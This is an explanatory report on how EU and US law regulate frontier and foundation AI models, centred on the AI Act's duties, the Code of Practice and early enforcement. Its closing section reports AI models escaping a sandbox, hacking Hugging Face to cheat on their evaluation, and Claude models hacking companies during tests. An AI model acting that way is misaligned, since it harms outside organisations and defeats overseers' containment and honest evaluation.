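# EU and US regulation of frontier and foundation AI models: how the rules differ and whether global standards will fragment

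## What are frontier and foundation models, and how did EU and US policy on them part ways?

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time.

The European Union and the United States both made policy for frontier and foundation models in 2023, but their approaches have since diverged. The EU regulates by statute, through its AI Act, which binds every company that puts a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the European market, wherever it is headquartered. "GPAI model" is the Act's legal term, roughly equivalent to "foundation model". The US has no comprehensive federal AI law. Presidents have relied on executive orders, a federal centre tests models by agreement with their developers,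 the Commerce Department controls exports, and several states have passed their own binding laws.

### One model under many products

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" to describe a change in how people build AI. Developers used to train a separate model for each task, such as translating text or flagging abusive comments, usually on examples that people had labelled by hand. The developer of a foundation model first trains it on a stand-in task, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence. This needs no hand-labelled data, so the training can use enormous amounts of text. The developer or someone else can then adapt the model to a particular job by training it a little more on specialised data (fine-tuning) or by describing the job in words. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175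 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and passably performed many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it.

This makes the model a shared input. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into firms that develop models, firms that fine-tune them, firms that build them into finished applications, and organisations that use the applications. A software company might use a model in a tool that screens job applicants, while a medical-device maker uses the same model in a tool that advises doctors. Neither company need see the training data. Because adapting a model costs far less than training one, thousands of products can be built on a single model.

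Bommasani and colleagues warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits the foundation model's flaws. Many downstream firms may discover the same flaw, but only the developer can examine the training process and fix it at the source.

Some dangers also aren't tied to a particular product. The examples in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and autonomous models that people fail to control. Rules for medical devices or hiring software would cover neither, because nobody sells a product for the declared purpose of helping to make a weapon.

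There are good reasons to regulate how models are used, as the EU has done. Harm depends on context, and the same model may draft a birthday poem and rank job applicants. Bommasani and colleagues also conceded that people can reason more easily about a specific system with specific users than about a model with countless possible users. These are weaker reasons to regulate only uses and leave the model itself alone, because the weapons risk arises before anyone has chosen a use.

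Several laws identify the most capable models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23, operations. The measure appeals to regulators because developers must reserve computing hardware in advance and can therefore work out the figure before training ends. But it is crude, because two models with the same compute can differ a good deal in ability, and as developers get more from each operation, a fixed threshold corresponds less closely to the capability legislators wanted it to track.

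### How EU product-safety law works

The EU based its AI Act on the method it already used to regulate goods such as toys and medical devices. That method, called the New Legislative Framework, has had its present form since 2008. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, describes it as a set of reference provisions that recur in each sector's legislation, which keeps the product laws consistent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the AI Act "a module within the New Legislative Framework".

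One example is a company that wants to sell an MRI scanner with AI software that helps read the images. EU legislators first set essential requirements, which describe the result they want in general terms. For a high-risk system, meaning one that can significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, the AI Act's requirements cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but they do not specify an error rate.

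Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC for AI, to turn the requirements into specifications that engineers can follow. If the Commission finds that a finished standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which, as the Commission explains, means the authorities must prove that the product breaks the law. A manufacturer may meet the requirements some other way, but it must then show that its product complies.

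Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The manufacturer does this alone for many products, but an outside organisation, known as a notified body, must check others. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) gives MRI scanners as an example. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU.

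After that, national market surveillance authorities take over. They inspect products on sale and can act against those that break the rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act, defines withdrawal as stopping a system from moving further down the supply chain, and recall as returning systems to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them once customers already have them.

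With this method, legislators do not have to rewrite the law whenever the technology changes, and companies get a concrete target. But it depends on standards being ready on time and on inspectors checking products. Ashton reports that authorities checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and that the Commission itself called market surveillance "insufficient".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which had been due on 2 August 2026, and gives the late arrival of AI standards as one reason. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as the scanner. The duties on general-purpose models kept their earlier dates.

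### Why a general-purpose model fits the mould badly

Product-safety assessment starts from a product's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) treats this concept as central to the rules for high-risk systems. For example, an assessor can ask whether the scanner's software is accurate enough to help a radiologist find tumours. But whether a general-purpose model is accurate enough depends on what customers use it for, such as poetry, tax advice or chemistry, and the developer does not know which use they will choose.

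The model is also not a finished product, because it needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system (*Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). It resembles a part that a manufacturer buys in, but unusually for a part, it determines most of what the finished product can do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as more of a service than a product.

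The framework's focus on the moment when a product first reaches the market also causes problems. Ashton notes that this focus already suits repaired or recycled goods poorly, and models change much more often. Developers update them after release and customers fine-tune them, and a heavily modified model may count as a new one with a new responsible provider. The European Commission has called the question of when this happens a difficult one "with potentially large economic implications". In later guidance, it said that not every modification creates a new model, which helps most of the firms that fine-tune but does not settle which ones do.

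A developer that runs a model on its own servers can recall it by switching it off for everyone, but one that has published the model's weights (the trained parameters) for download cannot retrieve the copies. The Commission therefore expects developers of the riskiest open models to assess and reduce the risks before release, because users can remove safeguards afterwards.

Legislators still kept some features of product law. A developer's duties begin when it places the model on the EU market, which the Commission says can happen through a programming interface or a cloud service as well as a download. But the legislators gave models a separate chapter rather than adding them to the high-risk category. The duties in that chapter apply whatever the model's eventual use, and the models have their own supervisor, the Commission's AI Office.

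Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), harmonised standards could give model developers a presumption of conformity too, but the standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems. In the meantime, model developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, but doing so does not shift the burden of proof in the same way.

### Regulations, statutes and executive orders

Much of the difference between Brussels and Washington comes down to the kind of legal instrument each has used.

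The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all member states without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. The Commission proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve it. Changing or repealing a regulation takes the same procedure, although the EU's Court of Justice can also strike one down if it conflicts with the EU treaties.

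The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules shows roughly how fast the EU can legislate under time pressure. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. The Commission can change some details faster by delegated act, including the compute threshold for the most advanced models, but Parliament or the Council may object.

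A US statute is similarly durable because repealing it requires another statute, though the courts can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. To enact a statute, the House and the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI legislation by early 2026, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center described the same gap in July.

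An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must rest on powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and it cannot appropriate money. Typical closing clauses in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), require agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations" and state that it gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. President Trump also stated in the order that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing scheme.

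The president who signed an executive order, or any successor, can revoke it immediately with a signature. Congress can override it by statute, and a court can block it. Regulations that an agency has formally adopted under an order are harder to remove because the agency usually must complete a new rulemaking.

An executive order can still affect a developer immediately where Congress has already given an agency power over companies, as it has with export controls, because the president can direct the agency to use that power. US federal policy can therefore tighten or loosen abruptly.

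### From 2021 to 2026

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI and had no separate regime for general-purpose models. OpenAI then released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament adopted a negotiating position with duties for foundation models in June 2023 and reached an informal agreement with the Council on 9 December, according to European Sources Online's chronology.

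At that point, EU and US policies were fairly close. About six weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an order that required the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results from developers of the largest models, and both the EU and the US used training compute to identify these models.

Scholars often attribute the later split to political tradition. The University of Turku's account draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's contrast between a rights-driven EU and a market-driven US. This explanation has some merit, but it does not explain the timing well. Within a week of taking office in January 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's order and issued Order 14179 against "barriers" to American leadership in AI. No single officeholder in Brussels could have revoked the AI Act this way. A US statute similar to Biden's order would probably have survived the election too, at least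 for a while.

The main events, in order:

- **21 April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament votes to add duties for foundation models.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which covers "dual-use foundation models".
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order.
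- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary federal access to "covered frontier models".
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce the model duties.

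## What does EU law require of developers of general-purpose AI models?

Chapter V of the AI Act (Articles 51 to 56) sets two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

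The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and supplies it in the EU under its own name. The Act excludes some models, chiefly those in research or prototyping before release, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. But the European Commission says the duties also apply to a model used internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

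| Duty | Ordinary GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model without systemic risk | GPAI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream firms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
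| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### Duties for every model

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, including the architecture, number of parameters, origin of the training data, training compute and energy used. The developer does not have to publish this file or submit it before release, but must provide it if the AI Office or a national authority asks.

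Developers must give downstream firms a second, smaller set of information, with enough detail for those firms to understand well what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. For example, the company in the previous section that screens job applicants will have to show that its software is accurate and robust, and it cannot do this well if it knows nothing about the model inside. The developer may still protect its trade secrets, so the two firms can easily disagree about how much information is enough.

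The copyright duty depends on a 2019 EU directive that lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper can reserve it with a machine-readable instruction on its website that tells crawlers to stay away. Article 53 requires a developer to have a policy for finding and obeying such reservations. Signatories of the Code also promise not to bypass paywalls, to keep their crawlers off known piracy sites, to reduce the risk that the model reproduces protected works, and to give rightsholders a way to complain.

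Recital 106 of the Act extends the copyright duty to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. A US company that trains in Texas would therefore have to respect opt-outs that have no general equivalent in US law. But the courts may not fully accept this extension, because a recital guides the interpretation of a law without creating duties by itself, and copyright is normally territorial.

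Developers must use an AI Office template for the public summary of training content. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, according to the Portuguese government's list *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, little more than a week before the duty began to apply. A developer must name the large public datasets it used, state whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller firms can list fewer domains. The summary does not name individual works, so a novelist can learn that a developer scraped a particular site, but usually not whether it copied a particular novel.

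Article 54 requires developers outside the EU, which include most of the leading ones, to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

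### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation, prepare the information for downstream firms, or appoint an EU representative. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

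Developers who qualify for the open-source exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which makes sense because published weights reveal very little about that data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, since releasing a model for free does not make its capabilities less dangerous.

Many models that people call "open" probably don't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption because of their licences. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict use once a customer exceeds a set number of users. Meta's Llama licences required companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. On the Commission's reading, Meta could not have claimed the exemption for those models, even though the restriction affected almost nobody.

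### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Article 51 places a model in the upper, systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

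The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training has finished. Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, allows the developer to argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

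The safety duties themselves take up four short points in Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in its current form:

- The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
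- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- It must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

None of these points contains a number, a named test or a limit on acceptable risk. Legislators had reason to be vague, because a list of tests written in 2023 would have been outdated by 2026. But a company cannot tell from "assess and mitigate" how many tests to run or when to cancel a release, and the Code of Practice is meant to provide that detail.

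### The Code's safety and security chapter

The idea of a code came late in the negotiations, in November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The final Act has both binding duties and a voluntary code, which looks like a compromise between their position and Parliament's.

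The AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts led the working groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The Code went through three drafts and several rounds of comments from developers, academics and civil society, and came out more than two months after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright cover all GPAI models, and the one on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk.

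A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. Several developers already had such documents, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework must state when the company will run extra evaluations during development, who is responsible for each risk, and what the company will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

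For each model, the company then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- The model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model could enable harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of many people's beliefs or behaviour, or those of important decision-makers.

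The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but it has much more discretion over these. Discrimination, for example, is not on the compulsory list, although it is a central concern in the rest of the AI Act.

The developer then analyses the risk. To assess whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a company would review the scientific literature and past incidents, describe how an attacker might use the model, and test the model's abilities. The tests might include questions about laboratory problems, or a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. They have to bring out the model's full abilities, so the evaluators may need a version without the usual refusals. The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how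 severe the harm is.

The company then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. In the biological example, a lower tier might be "gives a novice significant help with a known pathogen" and a higher one "helps an expert design a new pathogen". The company explains which safeguards make each tier acceptable and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has fixed the problem. It can add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or withdraw the model.

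This is the weakest part of the Code, because the company chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. That may be unavoidable, since there is no agreed figure for, for example, how much help with biology is too much. The Commission could have imposed limits anyway, at the risk of choosing badly. Without them, two signatories could release equally dangerous models under different criteria and both comply. To challenge this, the AI Office would have to argue that one company's criteria are not "appropriate", which is harder to prove than a failed test.

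The company must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, justifies its decision to go ahead, and names the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, so that the AI Office can check more than the scores. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it first sends an interim version. The company does not need the AI Office to approve the report before it releases the model.

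In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, which provides some check on the company. There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard.

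The remaining commitments cover security, company governance and incidents. A signatory must protect its unreleased weights against outside attackers and insiders, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. It must give its board or another senior body oversight of systemic risk, and it may not retaliate against staff who share concerns with the authorities. It must also report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the severity of the harm.

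### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025. The Commission promised to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, rather than examine from scratch how they meet each duty. It may also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented their commitments as acting in good faith.

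Following a harmonised standard would give a developer a presumption of conformity, which signing the Code does not. The European Union stated in its amending regulation of July 2026 that codes "have limited legal effect". The Commission could therefore find that a company had followed the Code fully and still broken Article 55. A company that departs from the Code has not automatically broken the law, because the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act.

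The Code was meant to serve only until a harmonised standard replaced it. No standard for the model duties is expected soon, so the Code has become the main guide to Articles 53 and 55.

The Code is legally voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

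### Who signed and who refused

By early August 2025, about 25 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was among them. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

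Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It supported the safety provisions but called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach" and considered other parts of the Act and Code harmful to innovation. The Commission accepted the partial signature and said xAI would have to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

The Commission's decision to let xAI sign only the safety chapter of the Code was legally odd. Article 56 expressly lets developers of less risky models join only the parts of a code that concern them, but it does not mention a frontier developer signing only the safety chapter. Nobody has much reason to challenge the decision in court, though, since it gives developers more choice and brought xAI into the part of the Code that deals with the worst risks.

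Meta refused to sign the Code at all. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would slow the development of frontier models in Europe. The Commission answered that Meta had to obey the Act whether it signed or not, and that companies that didn't sign might face closer scrutiny.

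Kaplan's complaint about scope has some merit. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, and a recital treats internal and independent testing as alternatives, whereas the Code normally requires both. The complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because without the Code a developer has only the four general points of Article 55 to follow. Meta therefore took on more uncertainty by refusing to sign.

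### What the 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules, replaced only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6). The old version, still on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by an implementing act (a formal decision that applies a law in detail) and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The new version removes this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result.

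It was never clear what "general validity" meant. On one reading, the Commission could have made the Code the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it. Meta and other non-signatories no longer face that possibility, but the Commission keeps a separate power under Article 56(9) to write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved code of practice", although the amendment removed the formal approval procedure. This oversight probably has little practical effect, because the European Union explains in the amendment's preamble that developers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

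The basic duties, the safety duties, the open-source exemption and the transition period for older models are all unchanged. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

Some changes elsewhere in the Act still affect GPAI developers. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs. The new text lists AI models among the things supplied, and a breach can now lead to a fine. The exception for open-source components does not cover GPAI models, so, read literally, the article would require a developer to have a written agreement even with a company that has only downloaded its free model. It is hard to see how that would work. The rule applies from December 2027 at the earliest, along with the other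 high-risk provisions, so the Commission has time to clarify it.

The AI Office, already responsible for the models, also gained exclusive supervision of most AI systems that a model's developer, or another company in its group, builds on that model. For example, if OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated company builds a chatbot on that model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot. There are exceptions for areas such as regulated products, law enforcement and finance.

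Another new provision, Article 4a, lets model developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. They must delete the data afterwards and meet several other conditions.

### Is this product-safety law?

Much of Chapter V of the AI Act is modelled on product law. The duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. These companies must keep technical documentation, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, much as authorities can with dangerous products. Developers that followed harmonised standards would be presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover, as under product law, but no such standards exist for these models.

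But the rules do not require conformity assessment, the central procedure of product law. A developer does not assess its model against detailed requirements for an intended purpose, sign a declaration of conformity or apply a CE mark, and no notified body checks the model before release. A single European supervisor oversees developers in place of national market surveillance authorities. The upper-tier duties also begin earlier than product duties normally do, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use.

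Those upper-tier duties more closely resemble the ones in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission designates platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take measures against those risks, and the Commission supervises the platforms directly. Chapter V follows the same sequence of designation, self-assessment, mitigation and central supervision. When a company builds an AI system into a very large platform, the EU now treats the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act as the starting point for assessing that system.

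The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that one bank's failure will spread to others. The European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, and it examines their internal risk models and governance as well as their results. The AI Office has a similar job under the Code when it reads a developer's framework and assesses whether the reasoning behind a release is sound.

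EU law gives the supervisor of general-purpose AI models weaker tools than the supervisors of banks and very large online platforms. A bank needs a licence and must meet numerical capital requirements set by law. A very large platform must pay for an independent audit every year. A model developer needs no licence and sets its own risk tiers. If it has not signed the Code of Practice, it does not have to bring in outside evaluators, although the Commission can order its own evaluation.

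## How can the EU enforce those rules, and what has it done since August 2026?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order developers to fix or withdraw them, and impose fines. By early December it had used only the first of these powers. It had asked more than 30 companies for information and sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions after their AI agents hacked other organisations during tests.

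### Requesting information and testing models

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that a developer must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for what they write.

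A company that doesn't answer the Commission's first request is not fined straight away. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. Similarly, under EU competition law, the Commission usually begins with a "simple request" and follows it with a binding decision if it has to.

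The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board of member states. The AI Office can check whether a developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate the EU-wide risks of a model with systemic risk, without first requesting documents. Such an investigation would most likely follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

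The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses to reach the model) or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. The kind of access matters because an ordinary API normally leaves the model's safeguards on, so evaluators might see a refusal where the underlying model could have given a dangerous answer. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that before the powers began, a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it received access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model "if needed".

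### Orders, commitments and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to order a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so it cannot issue that order on the basis of a worrying news report alone.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting information, access or measures. If the developer offers, in a dialogue about measures, to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

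Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine on it in 2026 would be about $12 billion. Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Because the maximum depends on the preceding year's turnover, it rises quickly for a fast-growing developer if the Commission is slow to impose a fine.

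These limits are lower than the 6% of turnover in the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the 4% in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But the Commission itself fines model developers, whereas national authorities enforce the GDPR, and some of them have been slow or short of staff.

An order to withdraw a model could cost its developer more than a fine would. It would also take the model away from every European company that had built a product on it, so the Commission will probably use this power only in emergencies.

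Under draft procedural rules from October 2026, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and so had direct knowledge of the process. Some accounts give 29 August or 1 September, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August. The September date seems to come from later coverage, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

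Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies.

Most of the companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

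Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security:

- How do they protect their models, and the buildings and hardware that the models run on, against theft by people or by AI?
- How much access do they give to external evaluators, and what do they do with safety recommendations from outside?
- How do they monitor the use of a model after its release?

Not every developer received a request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them for months. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company that received no request was complying well or merely talking to the Commission a lot. At least on safety, the Commission chose a narrower approach than the one Christoph had suggested in May, which was to ask every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it was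 keeping its commitments. That would have given the AI Office a baseline for comparing signatories.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests.

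A Commission official said that both companies had told it about the incidents before the news became public, Reuters reported. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The Commission requires developers to report serious incidents through a secure platform called EU SEND.

In July the Commission could only request more information, because it had no power to compel an answer until 2 August. In October it sent both companies formal questions about the incidents. By then it had judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

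In November the Commission asked for further details. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects:

- the number of incidents
- where the incidents had affected the EU
- changes that each company had since made to its risk assessment, security and safety practices
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission was still asking in November how many incidents there had been, which suggests that it did not have a complete count or did not trust the one it had. The reporting duty seems to have worked for the incidents that made headlines, but only the companies know how many others there were.

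If the answers are inadequate, the Commission could evaluate the models under Article 92. Evaluators could measure how well the models hack, but they would probably learn little about why the test environments failed to contain them. For that, the Commission needs the companies' own records, such as the design of the environment, the logs, and any risk assessment they wrote before the test.

The larger uncertainty is whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach for this reason. The argument for applying it is that Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

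The answer may depend on whether the developer had already released the model in the EU. If it had, its duties for that model had begun, and it would be odd if they lapsed whenever its staff ran another test. The case for the exemption looks much stronger for a model the developer had never released. Either company could also argue that the Commission may not fine it for anything it did before 2 August, because Article 101 did not yet apply.

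Binding commitments would avoid these arguments. OpenAI could, for example, offer to run its hacking tests only on networks with no route to the internet, and the Commission could make the offer binding and close the case. Europe would get safer tests quickly, but the case would leave open whether the Act covers a model that escapes before release.

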